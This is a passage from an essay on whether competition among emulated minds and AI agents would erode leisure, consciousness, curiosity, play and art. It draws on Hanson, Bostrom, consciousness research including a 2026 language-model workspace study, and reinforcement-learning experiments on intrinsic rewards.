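Competition would push ems into lives of constant work only if they could be copied freely enough to undercut one another. Hanson expects most ems to guard themselves closely against theft, since a pirate who stole one copy could make millions of slaves. A clan could also restrict its own numbers to keep its price up, as software companies do, and Shulman expects superorganisms to be good at this. The clan could spend the profit, a form of slack, on research or holidays. The profit would last only until another clan could do the job, unless all the clans that could do it stuck to an agreement.

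It also matters who pays for new ems. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom later argued that if new ems could draw on a common fund, their numbers would probably rise until resources ran short, but that this need not happen if parents had to provide for their own offspring. Suppose two families each have enough income to run 1,000 ems. One keeps ten members, each with an income 100 times their running cost, and the other makes 1,000. The small family stays rich, yet 99% of all ems live at subsistence. A rule that each family must support its own copies would therefore protect families that chose to stay small, but the typical em would still live at subsistence. Somebody would also have to enforce the rule and decide when a copy had become different enough to leave the family and claim rights of her own.

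Governments could limit copying directly. A reader of *This is the Dream Time* thought it unreasonable to assume free reproduction everywhere, since those in charge would restrict it wherever it caused them trouble. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent subsistence wages, but thinks it would require intrusive surveillance. Competition between states makes limits harder to keep. If an unregulated economy doubled every two weeks and a regulated one every four, the first would grow about 8,000 times as much in a year. Shulman expects that states would abandon their rules to avoid falling so far behind. He also suggests that rival powers could check each other's compliance by sending joint teams of trusted copies as inspectors, then restoring them to an earlier saved state so that they carry no secrets home. An em population large enough to transform the world economy would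 need enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, which would be hard to hide from inspectors.

Property rights matter most to people who would live on savings. An economist writing at Econlib reported that he and Hanson had come to agree that people could remain well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running. Bostrom fears that powerful rivals might take what the others owned, or persuade governments to rewrite the law in their favour. *Superintelligence 18* gives a less worrying account, provided that people invest early and don't multiply too much. Secure property would let people who already had wealth keep their leisure and their art. It would not stop wages from falling, though, and faster-growing rivals might be the first to reach distant resources that nobody yet owns.

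The hardest assumption to accept today is that ems would arrive before other software could do their work. The 1994 essay starts from the possibility that artificial intelligence is hard to build. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems appear. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that he had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human abilities in the past 20 years. The typical answer was 5–10%, which implies that reaching human abilities would take two to four centuries in total. AI has since advanced much faster than that, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Rutt added that software designed from scratch could avoid human limits, such as holding only about seven items in mind at once. Hanson replied that his forecast would still apply to whichever jobs ems did best.

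The argument about wages also applies to other AI systems, because any program that could do a lawyer's work could be copied as easily as an emulated lawyer. But ems would start with human desires, including a desire for free evenings, and competition would favour those who had it least. Other AI systems might never have that desire. People who owned machines with human abilities and kept control of them could have much more leisure than Hanson's ems. Hanson wrote in 1994 that having such machines, if they were loyal, could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and that there would then be hardly any reason to work except for pleasure.

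## Whether capable minds need consciousness

However hard Hanson's ems work, they still have experiences. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the Mindless Outsourcers, competition eventually removes even those.

In this scenario, engineers learn to isolate single abilities in one emulation and connect them to abilities from another. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards standard modules. An em can buy time on an arithmetic module to do her accounts instead of keeping up her own arithmetic. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans her goals and runs her life better than she could. Some ems prefer to do these things themselves, as some people still knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

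Buying a service doesn't make anyone unconscious, but Bostrom fears that once an em has handed over enough of her mental work, there may be no experience left in either what remains of her or the modules she hires. He points out that most people don't think a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel, or that a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain harms that part. A society of such remnants and modules could be rich and inventive but have nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom wouldn't mind if its inhabitants were machines, so long as they were conscious.

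Bostrom concedes that the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. An arithmetic module might work well only if engineers had tailored it to a particular language module, and tailored both to a particular executive module. He refers to the economics of firms, which do some jobs themselves and buy in others, depending partly on the cost of dealing with outsiders. Suppose an em can do a calculation herself at a cost of 10 or buy it for 6. If explaining the problem and checking the answer cost another 3, she saves 1 by buying. If they cost 5, doing it herself is cheaper. Common standards would reduce this extra cost, and Bostrom sees no good reason to be confident that outsourcing would stop at bundles of human size. Human minds may be the best design only for brains, which can't copy a module or send large amounts of data directly to one another.

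### When competition would remove consciousness

The worry assumes that consciousness uses resources, such as time or computing power, and that an agent could do the same work with fewer resources without it. Competitors would gain by dropping consciousness only if both assumptions were true.

Whether the premises are true depends on what consciousness is. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of the word. Information is access-conscious if a mind can use it freely to reason, control action and report what it knows. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it feels like to taste coffee or have a headache. Bostrom is worried about losing phenomenal consciousness.

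Some scientists think there is nothing more to experience than access. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialized systems that work in parallel and without awareness. People become conscious of something when it enters a small shared channel that broadcasts it to all these systems. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, hold that being conscious of something is that broadcast, "nothing more, nothing less". If they are right, an em who replaced her workspace with a more efficient one that did the same job would still be conscious. Competition could remove her experience only if she could manage without the broadcast.

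The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that views of this kind would rule out consciousness in all current AI systems. They would presumably rule it out in ems too, so the workers in Hanson's economy would lack consciousness even before any outsourcing. Competition among software agents would not affect whether they had experiences, but it would still matter to living people, who might lose resources to the agents.

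The worst case for Bostrom may be a view on which consciousness depends on a computer's physical wiring rather than its program. *Is Anyone Home?* (Bishop, 2018) describes such a view, which leads Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch to doubt that any conventional digital computer could be conscious. If somebody built an unconventional computer that was conscious and ran the same programs, it would do the same work as an ordinary one. If it cost even slightly more, employers would have no commercial reason to buy it, and both premises would be true.

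Other philosophers think that experience has no effects at all. If so, selection could not favour it, but it could not slow an agent down either, so the first premise would be false. Experience would survive only by accompanying something useful, as the thump of a heart accompanies the pumping of blood without contributing to it. Surgeons can now fit pumps that move blood continuously, and some patients who have them have no detectable pulse. A designer might similarly remove experience without intending to or noticing. An awkward consequence of this view is that experience isn't the reason people talk about it.

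### What people can do without awareness

Experiments on people bear on both premises, because psychologists can compare how people respond to the same thing with and without awareness of it. In masking experiments, a researcher flashes a word for a few hundredths of a second and then covers it with a pattern. Viewers report seeing no word, but the hidden word can still speed up their response to a related one. People with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain that first receives signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, but when asked to guess where a light is in that area, some of them do far better than chance.

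People with blindsight can do less with what they don't consciously see. In a 2008 experiment by Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey, a man with blindsight was asked to name the place where a light had not appeared. He could do this where he saw normally, but in his blind field he tended to name the place where the light was. The signal could influence his answer, but he could not use it to follow the instruction.

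Awareness also seems to help people connect things across time. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people can learn to blink at the tone without being aware of the connection. Dehaene and Naccache report that when the two are separated by one or two seconds, people need to be aware of the connection to learn it. A sleeping person's brain can still register that the last note in a series differs from the one before it, but people need to be conscious to notice that a whole series breaks an earlier pattern.

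These abilities involve delays. A sight or sound takes about a quarter of a second to enter the human workspace, and attending to one thing can delay awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds. This gives the first premise some support, at least in brains. The second premise has less support, because people can't use information as flexibly when they aren't aware of it. But the experiments identify awareness mostly by what people report, so they are better evidence about access than about experience. They also show only how human brains do these jobs, and an engineer might find another way to do them.

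Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, argue that consciousness gives an animal a survey of its body and surroundings that helps it make complex decisions. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a kind of open-ended learning as a marker of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of colour and smell means food, even if the food comes later, and can unlearn this if the food turns bad. It can also build on what it has learned to learn something else. Ginsburg and Jablonka think an animal needs much of the machinery of consciousness to learn in this way. If there is no other way to do it, competitors that need to keep learning will keep that machinery. But the proposal concerns animals, and a machine might learn equally well by other means.

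### Whether experts outgrow consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider, who helped design a behavioural test for machine consciousness, has suggested that a superintelligence might outgrow consciousness. People seem to need conscious attention mainly for tasks that are new or difficult. A learner driver has to concentrate on every gear change, but an experienced driver can change gear while thinking about dinner. A superintelligence would be an expert in practically everything, so it might do everything automatically.

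This makes the second premise more plausible, since it describes a way of doing without consciousness that we know from our own lives. But an agent could be expert in every skill without having rehearsed every combination of them. An agent with 1,000 skills could use four different ones in about 994 billion sequences. A million copies, each rehearsing one sequence per second, could get through them in 12 days. With ten skills there are about 10^30 sequences, and the same copies would need far longer than the age of the universe. Such an agent would still meet problems it had never rehearsed, and rivals would have a reason to create them.

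A capable mind could handle new problems by a flexible process that involved no conscious experience. Schneider offers this only as a possibility, so her argument doesn't depend on showing that it is likely. Her suggestion is strongest for a world where little is left to discover and the same tasks recur forever.

### A workspace that nobody designed

Language models offer a test of how far practice can replace flexible thought, because they train on more text than anyone could read. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something like the brain's workspace in the company's own models. For each word or fragment in a model's vocabulary, they worked out which pattern of internal activity made the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later in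 the text. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to separate what the model was ready to say in general from what it was about to say in one particular text. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

The researchers then edited the patterns to see what depended on them. They asked the model Claude how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model although the word was not in the text. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also replaced "France" with "China" during questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to match, which suggests that different parts of the model were using the same record.

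Some abilities did not use the J-space. The researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. This fits Schneider's picture, in which well-practised skills run automatically.

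Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that deleting the most active contents of the J-space had a more drastic effect. Claude could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller, intact model.

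Some results resemble the experiments on people. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that hinted at France and asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the pattern for France from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked to, but it also named France about five times as often when asked for a different country. Like the man with blindsight, it could use the information to give the obvious answer but had trouble using it to avoid that answer.

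Nobody designed the J-space; it emerged because training rewarded performance, much as competition would. Pressure to perform well thus seems to have created the function that Bostrom's outsourcers are supposed to lose. For anyone who thinks that experience consists in global broadcast, this is modest evidence against the second premise. It shows only that a workspace was useful in one kind of network, and a different design might reason just as well without one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the findings on a model from outside Anthropic, so they are less likely to be a quirk of Claude.

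Other scientists hold the theory of recurrent processing, which says that a process is conscious because loops feed high-level results back to earlier stages. In the brain, signals circulating in loops sustain the workspace, but in Claude information passes through the layers only once for each piece of text. If this theory is right, training has already produced something that performs some of the functions of consciousness without the experience.

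### What a workspace can tell us about experience

Anthropic accepts that the experiments don't show that Claude can feel anything. Disabling the J-space made Claude's language flatter and more mechanical when it described what it was like to be itself, but the same thing happened when it described someone else's experience in an imaginary scene. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude produce language about experience, whoever it belongs to.

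Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also doubt that the study has established a true workspace. They find strong evidence that the model can use some of its internal information more freely than the rest. But this information might reach other parts of the model by many unrelated routes rather than in a single stream, and the study did not find the separate specialist systems that the theory describes. They think the results should make people slightly more confident that language models have experiences, but still very uncertain.

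They also raise a more general problem. Scientists developed the workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious processes in humans. Anything both kinds share, such as taking place in living cells, would not show up in the comparison, even if consciousness were impossible without it. An AI system could have everything the theory mentions and still lack such a condition.

Butlin and Robert Long had led the best-known attempt to judge AI systems by such theories. In 2023, they and 17 co-authors used several scientific theories of consciousness to derive a list of indicators, features that a conscious system should have. Their report concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious but found no obvious technical obstacle to building one with the indicators. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) counts fourteen indicators and stresses that the method assumes that the right computations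 are enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. In a newer version of the report, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues use the indicators to adjust how likely they think a particular system is to be conscious. Several of them published a follow-up on mimicry in 2026, *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants*. Mimicry is a serious problem with language models because they learn from the writing of people who constantly describe their experiences.

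*Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* sets out the reasoning as a formula:

odds after finding the indicator = odds before × P(indicator if conscious) / P(indicator if not conscious)

Suppose someone thinks a system has a 10% chance of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 9. If conscious machines are four times as likely as unconscious ones to have a workspace, finding a workspace in the system raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If both kinds of machine are equally likely to have one, the chance stays at 10%. To find out whether the right ratio is four or one, researchers would need a set of machines they already knew to be conscious or unconscious, and nobody has such a set.

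The disagreement extends to particular tests. Dehaene and Naccache suggested giving Claude a test that uses a series of notes, because in people, responding to the whole pattern depends on consciousness. But *Babies bees and bots on the hunt for markers of consciousness*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that an AI system passing the same test would be little or no evidence that it was conscious. The essay's author had used the test to argue about when consciousness emerges in human development, and came to doubt whether a marker that works for adults works even for infants.

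Bostrom would use his taxes and subsidies here too, because he thinks a ban on outsourcing would waste more. A tax of 2 would stop the em from buying the calculation that saved her 1, but she would still buy a service that saved her 5. Uncertainty about consciousness makes these measures hard to target, because the government would have to know which purchases put consciousness at risk. If it relied on the workspace theory and Seth turned out to be right, it would subsidize software that felt nothing. Owners of unconscious systems would also have a reason to add whatever features the inspectors looked for, if the subsidy exceeded their cost.

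### Life inside the economy

Bostrom later described the empty society as "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander replied in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) that consciousness might return at a higher level. He imagines an economy of tiny, extremely fast agents that have reached the limits of technology and act almost entirely on reflex. Any agent that does something less than perfectly productive disappears. An outsider looking at a cubic metre of this economy might not realize that it contained agents, and might see only matter following strange laws.

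Alexander suggests that life could evolve under these laws as it did under the laws of physics. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, and people have found patterns that copy themselves. The economy might likewise produce eddies and cycles, then self-copying patterns, and eventually intelligent creatures. No agent would have to give up any profit, since the creatures would consist of what the agents were already doing. The creatures might study the economy for their whole history and mistake it for physics. He also suggests that the economy as a whole might come to resemble an organism, as an ant colony does.

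He calls this "a very faint glimmer of hope" and admits that much of the post should have been a science fiction story. The idea does have one strength, which is that the patterns would not need slack to survive. Competition can remove a burden only if some agent would gain by removing it, and nobody has a reason to interfere with a pattern that burdens no one.

But most patterns that affect their surroundings would probably cause someone a loss. Businesses lose money in a slump and try to protect themselves against the next one, and perfectly productive agents would be much better at this. If a self-copying pattern tied up materials or delayed deliveries, they would have a reason to break it up. The Game of Life example is also less encouraging than it looks, because people had to design the self-copying patterns with great care. A grid that starts at random usually settles into scattered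 debris that stays still or repeats.

The reply also depends on what consciousness is. Patterns of trade could in principle be conscious if consciousness consists in global broadcast, but not if it requires living tissue. Alexander later found the idea that such patterns could be conscious hard to believe. In Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, he imagines a company in which ten employees email reports to a boss, who emails back decisions. As far as he can tell, the company meets the conditions of the workspace theory, and he asks whether somebody has died if it goes out of business. This objection applies most directly to his idea that the whole economy might be like an organism. It is weaker against creatures that evolved inside the economy, whose relation to its agents would be roughly that of an animal to its cells.

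Even if such creatures appeared, they would not help anyone who had outsourced her own functions until she no longer existed, and they might not care about music or friendship. Alexander accepts that they might build an economy of their own and fall into the same trap.

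## Whether pleasure, curiosity and play help an agent perform

Competition might leave workers conscious but miserable, if misery made them better at their jobs. A purely competitive redesign would keep enjoyment, curiosity and playfulness only as long as they did something useful that the agent couldn't achieve another way with fewer resources.

### The most productive mood

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how an emulated worker, or em, would feel. He warns readers not to put themselves in the worker's place, because most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but a mind selected or altered for the job may feel differently. Owners could adjust an em's mood with the software equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, and if they wanted the highest return, they would choose whichever mood produced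 the most work. An owner of a million ems who found a mood that raised output by 1% would gain as much as from 10,000 extra workers, whether the mood was joyful or bleak.

People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has helped people in most times and occupations, it might help ems too. Bostrom finds this argument weak, because moods that suited hunter-gatherers need not suit altered minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may have spread mainly because it showed others that a person was healthy, popular and expecting good fortune. In that case, people are more cheerful than their work requires, and an employer who could inspect an em's condition directly would not need cheerfulness as a sign of it.

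Happy workers might also be prone to flights of fancy, while anxious or sullen ones might stick to the task and make fewer mistakes. At worst, work might feel like running up a steep treadmill for 49 years, with no break before death. Bostrom treats this as only one possibility. He thinks it quite possible that most jobs would be done best in a state of "joyful eagerness", in which case the em economy could be close to paradise. Since nobody knows which would happen, he wants somebody to be able to intervene if things go badly.

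He adds that later machines may work without pleasure or pain. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players without any prospect of feeling exhilarated afterwards. The piece suggests that pain began as a reflex for pulling a limb away from harm and grew into a general signal not to repeat an action. A program can learn not to repeat an action by lowering its forecast of how good the result will be.

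Chess is an easy case, though, because the program always has the rules and the full board position. An agent without such complete information often can't tell which of its actions are bringing it closer to its goal.

### Doing better by wanting something else

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. Designers usually reward what they want done. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether a simulated animal would gain more fitness if it were rewarded for something other than fitness.

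In one experiment the animal lived on a six-by-six grid with a closed box in each of two corners. When it opened a box, it had one step to eat the food inside before the food escaped. The box later closed at random. Each meal added one point of fitness. In the hardest version the animal lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000, so it could not gain any fitness in that half of its life.

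The researchers tried about 54,000 ways of assigning rewards. The best one penalized the animal 0.05 per step when it was hungry, but only 0.01 if a box was half-open. Animals with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives opening boxes, which an observer would have called playing. As soon as food appeared, they began eating at nearly their full rate, while animals whose reward depended only on eating had to start learning at that point.

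A second experiment put food in one corner and water in another. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward schemes made thirst slightly unpleasant, with an extra penalty of 0.04. Animals without any such penalty scored lower. Even a slightly excessive aversion to thirst could also hurt performance, because the animals drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

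In both experiments, the animals with the best rewards received slightly negative numbers for most of their lives. An animal that got zero for being hungry did very poorly in the food-and-water world. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because new animals expected about zero from everything, so only a penalty could make what they had tried look worse than what they hadn't. This bears on Bostrom's question, since mild and almost constant discontent was the most productive setting. But a negative number in a small program need not feel like anything, and a different learning method might not need negative rewards.

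### A bird that forgets

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, examined more closely why separate goals help. A simulated bird searched for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. In one version the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had checked.

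The researchers searched for the reward that would lead this bird to eat the most worms, and arrived at

reward = 0.147E + 0.989(1 − 1/c)

where E is 1 just after the bird has eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last did the same thing in the same situation. If it repeats itself at once, c is 1 and the second part is zero. If it does something it hasn't done for ten steps, the second part is 0.89, about six times what it gets for a worm. The results per 1,000 steps were:

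| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Cares only about worms | 0.009 |
| Cares mainly about novelty | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird that cared only about worms did far worse than one that wandered at random. If competition is like the designer and growth is like the worms, this result is a good reason to doubt that competition must produce agents that care only about growth. Such an agent, if it had limited foresight, could lose to a rival that was more interested in trying new things.

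However, the bird with a memory ate 50% more worms than the novelty-seeker, without needing to care about novelty. In another version, the bird could see the worm, which was sometimes eight steps away, but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. An interest in novelty made no difference if the bird couldn't plan at all or could plan eight or more steps. In between, it helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of foresight would. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from goals that differed from its designer's. An agent that improved its own memory and foresight would therefore remove the reasons for its curiosity.

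Sometimes an agent does better by avoiding what it doesn't understand than by being curious about it. A third bird lived in a world with a dark room in the middle, where it couldn't tell two squares apart. When it cared only about worms, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward made it dislike places where its predictions kept failing, so it walked the long way round and ate more than six times as much. The same reward also worked well in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

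These worlds are tiny, and the researchers found the best rewards by repeatedly simulating the animals. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that such an exhaustive search is impractical for larger problems, but argues that nearly all learning agents have limits that a well-chosen inner reward could offset.

### Calculating instead of being curious

The main objection to relying on these results is that an agent that understands why curiosity helps could get the benefit without the drive. It could estimate the value of information, which is how much better it should expect to do if it learns something before choosing. Suppose it must choose between a field that yields 10 units and one that has a 30% chance of yielding 20 and otherwise yields nothing. Without more information, it should choose the first. If it could inspect the second field before choosing,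 its expected yield would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 units. The inspection is therefore worth 3 units, so the agent should inspect if doing so uses up 2 units but not if it uses up 4, however interesting the field looks.

Some discoveries are hard to foresee, such as treasure under an odd patch of ground. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* replies that an agent could learn from past surprises which kinds of oddity are usually worth investigating. It might always investigate strange noises, but look at discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. It could also correct the biases in human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People have found stories about Thor's anger more gripping than the mathematics of lightning, although the mathematics is more useful. An agent that already investigated whatever was worth investigating would find a pill that made it feel curious as pointless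 as people would find a pill that made them love opening car doors.

But calculation also uses resources. Suppose an agent meets 100 odd things. Investigating each one uses 2 units of resources, and 30 of them turn out to yield 10 units each. A curious agent that investigates everything gains 300 units and uses 200, leaving 100. An agent that could work out in advance which 30 were valuable would be left with 240, minus whatever it used to work that out. If it used more than 1.4 units per odd thing, the curious agent does better. Exact calculation can take a great deal of computation in practice, and simple substitutes can work well. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng, in which an agent with a bonus for actions it had rarely tried caught up fairly quickly with an ideal agent that weighed every possibility.

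So agents with limited computing power will need shortcuts, but a shortcut need not be something they care about. The calculating agent could work out once that odd things are worth investigating on average, then routinely investigate them all. It would do what the curious agent did and finish with the same 100. They would behave differently only if circumstances changed. If only ten of the next 100 odd things were valuable, investigating them all would lose 100. The calculating agent would stop once it noticed, while the curious one would still have a reason to continue.

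The curious agent's one advantage here is that it would find out if odd things became valuable again, whereas an agent that had stopped looking might not. An agent that calculates carefully could allow for this by checking a few odd things every year, though it would have to guess how many.

Curiosity may also matter more while an agent is still learning. A reader of Soares's post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* accepted that a superintelligence could produce curious behaviour through planning, but asked how it would become a superintelligence. The reader thought a curiosity drive, which rewards a learner for practising on its own, was a very effective way to become one. This is a good reason to expect developers to build some curious machines, but a weaker reason to expect a mature machine to stay curious if it can edit itself.

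A self-designer might also keep its drives but adjust them constantly. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for using an agent's own experience to improve its inner reward during its lifetime. The method makes good drives easier to find but does little to protect them. An agent that retuned its curiosity every day according to results would lose that curiosity soon after it stopped helping, much as the calculating agent drops its routine.

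### What happens to boredom

People also explore because repetition bores them. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom helps an organism decide when to stop using what it knows and look for something better. A planner can make that decision without feeling bored. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* imagines a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice, until further improvements became negligible. It would then turn all its other galaxies into cheesecake made from the best recipe and eat that forever, and none of this would be a mistake by its own standards.

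The cheesecake eater can stop exploring because the best recipe stays the best. The forgetful bird did best if it kept exploring, because the worms kept moving. Agents with competitors are in a situation more like the bird's, since rivals keep changing what works. Competition could therefore sustain exploration for a very long time. But the agents would explore whatever might give them an advantage, and most of what people find interesting might not give them one.

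Soares separates three things people call curiosity: behaviour that helps an agent understand the world, a drive that evolved to produce that behaviour, and something people enjoy and value for its own sake. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that an agent's need for the behaviour doesn't show that it will value curiosity. The forgetful bird had the behaviour and a simple kind of drive, but its reward of 1 − 1/c contained no wonder or love of understanding. A civilization of such agents might explore more than people ever have and still have lost what people value in exploring.

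An agent that already has the human kind of curiosity may prefer to keep it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that even an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, but a note limits this claim to AIs that don't prefer the emotional way. An em that loved finding things out would have that preference and could refuse the edit, for the same reason that an art lover would refuse to stop loving art. It would then forgo whatever efficiency the calculation offered.

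### What play is for

Play looks more wasteful than curiosity, because young animals spend energy on it and sometimes get hurt. Many biologists have supposed that it must bring some benefit. Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001), in *Mammalian Play*, proposed that it trains animals for the unexpected. In a real chase or fight, an animal often loses control suddenly, as when it slips or gets knocked over. In play, animals deliberately put themselves in awkward positions, and so learn to recover their balance and stay calm. *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain* (2014) stresses that they do this in a rewarding setting. If that is right, the pleasure of play serves to make young animals seek out experiences that would otherwise frighten them.

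Some observations fit the idea that play prepares animals for adult life. Reed College's *Adaptive Value*, a course page on the evolution of play, reports that cheetah cubs who ran long distances in play also tended to chase real prey further and were more successful at making contact with it. But this could be because strong, well-fed cubs are better at both playing and hunting.

Field studies of wild meerkats seem to have found little sign that play-fighting makes young animals better fighters. But such results would barely test Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff's hypothesis that play helps animals learn to recover from surprises, since a meerkat might get better at this without winning more fights. The hypothesis is hard to test in any species because experimenters usually can't stop a young animal from playing without also isolating it from other animals.

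Even if play trains animals to handle surprises, a machine might not need it. A commenter under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that kittens have to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into them, so every generation must learn to pounce from the beginning, which takes at least half a year. A robot cat could start with software that was already trained and adapt to its particular body within minutes.

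The robot's training would still resemble play in that it prepares the robot for the unexpected, as play may do for the kitten. Developers often train such software in simulations where the body and surroundings keep changing, so that the real world is like one more variation. But the software needn't enjoy the practice, and one round of training can serve any number of robots. A million kittens that each play for 500 hours play for 500 million hours in total, whereas a million copies of one trained program would need only 500 hours of training between them, plus some retraining whenever the world changed too much.

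Copying would have a similar effect on ems, who would keep whatever their originals had learned from playing as children. They might still love games, since they would have human minds, but they would no longer need to play to learn those things. Play would then add nothing to their fitness unless it gave them rest or kept their skills fresh.

### Why the best signal may not be beautiful

Art, dance and jokes may serve a different function, as ways of showing off. Bostrom notes that people did such things in the Pleistocene, so they can't just be a by-product of modern plenty. A display can work as a signal if it is hard to fake. Suppose an employer would pay 5 more to an em it believed to be skilled. A skilled em can compose a good song at a cost of 2, but an unskilled one needs so many attempts that the same song costs it 6. The skilled em gains 3 by composing, while the unskilled one would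 lose 1, so the employer can treat the song as proof of skill.

Bostrom doubts that this would save art, because ems don't need mates, auditors may be cheaper, and some displays would be no loss. In the example, if an auditor can certify the skill for 1, the skilled em saves 1 by giving up the song. The audit only has to be hard to fake, so it can cost an honest em very little. The song would survive if it revealed something auditors missed, such as originality, and if employers would pay enough extra for that quality.

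The reliable signal that takes the least effort may also be ugly or pointless. Bostrom writes that even if future minds did display their qualities to one another, the display might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. If reciting a million random digits took a skilled em 1.5 units of effort and an unskilled one 6, it would prove skill as well as the song did with less effort, so competing ems would have a reason to recite digits. Bostrom thinks that music, poetry and humour plausibly improve life apart from any social advantage, but he doubts that costly fashions or the bravado that leads to gang violence do.

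## What self-redesign costs and what a designer cannot know

The comparison between composing songs and reciting digits left out the edit itself. An em would have to alter a working mind to give up its songs, which takes effort, may go wrong, and may bring less benefit than the designer expected. So even an agent that wants only to grow may leave some of its inefficiencies alone.

### A bad bet

Suppose an agent earns 100 a year, expects to last another 20 years, and wastes 1% of its income on a habit. Removing the habit would save 20 in total and cost 5, so the agent would gain 15 if all goes well. But if the edit could destroy the agent, it puts the whole 2,000 at risk, and the agent should keep the habit if the chance of ruin is above 0.75% (15 divided by 2,000).

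In general, an edit is worth making only if

w > c + pL

where w is the share of its resources that the agent wastes, c is the cost of the edit as a share of everything it expects to earn, p is the chance that the edit goes badly wrong, and L is the share it would then lose. In the example w is 1%, c is 0.25% and L is 100%. A longer life helps only a little. If the agent expected to last 200 years, c would fall to 0.025% and the agent could accept a risk of 0.975%, but it could never accept more than the 1% it hoped to save. Smaller savings need safer edits. If a habit wastes 0.01%, one chance of ruin in 10,000 cancels the whole gain, even if the edit costs nothing.

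These risks also add up. An agent with 20 such habits might remove each one at a 0.5% risk of destroying itself. Every edit passes the test, but the combined risk is almost 10%.

### Effects too small to see

So far the agent has known exactly how much the habit wastes. To find out, it could run trials with and without the habit. By a standard statistical rule, the number of trials needed in each group is about

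16 × variance / difference²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If outcomes typically vary by 10% and dropping the habit would improve them by 0.01%, the variation is 1,000 times as large as the improvement. The agent needs 16 × 1,000², or 16 million, trials in each group. (For a habit with a 1% effect, the rule asks for 1,600 trials in each group. The 800 in the earlier chess example made the expected difference two standard errors, and an agent that insisted on seeing a gap that large would miss the effect about half the time.)

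The same rule gives the smallest effect that a certain number of trials will usually reveal:

| Trials in each group | Smallest effect usually detected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 0.04% |
| 16 million | 0.01% |

Trying many edits and keeping whatever looks good doesn't solve this problem. Out of 1,000 useless edits, about 25 would look like improvements by chance, and each would carry a risk of damage.

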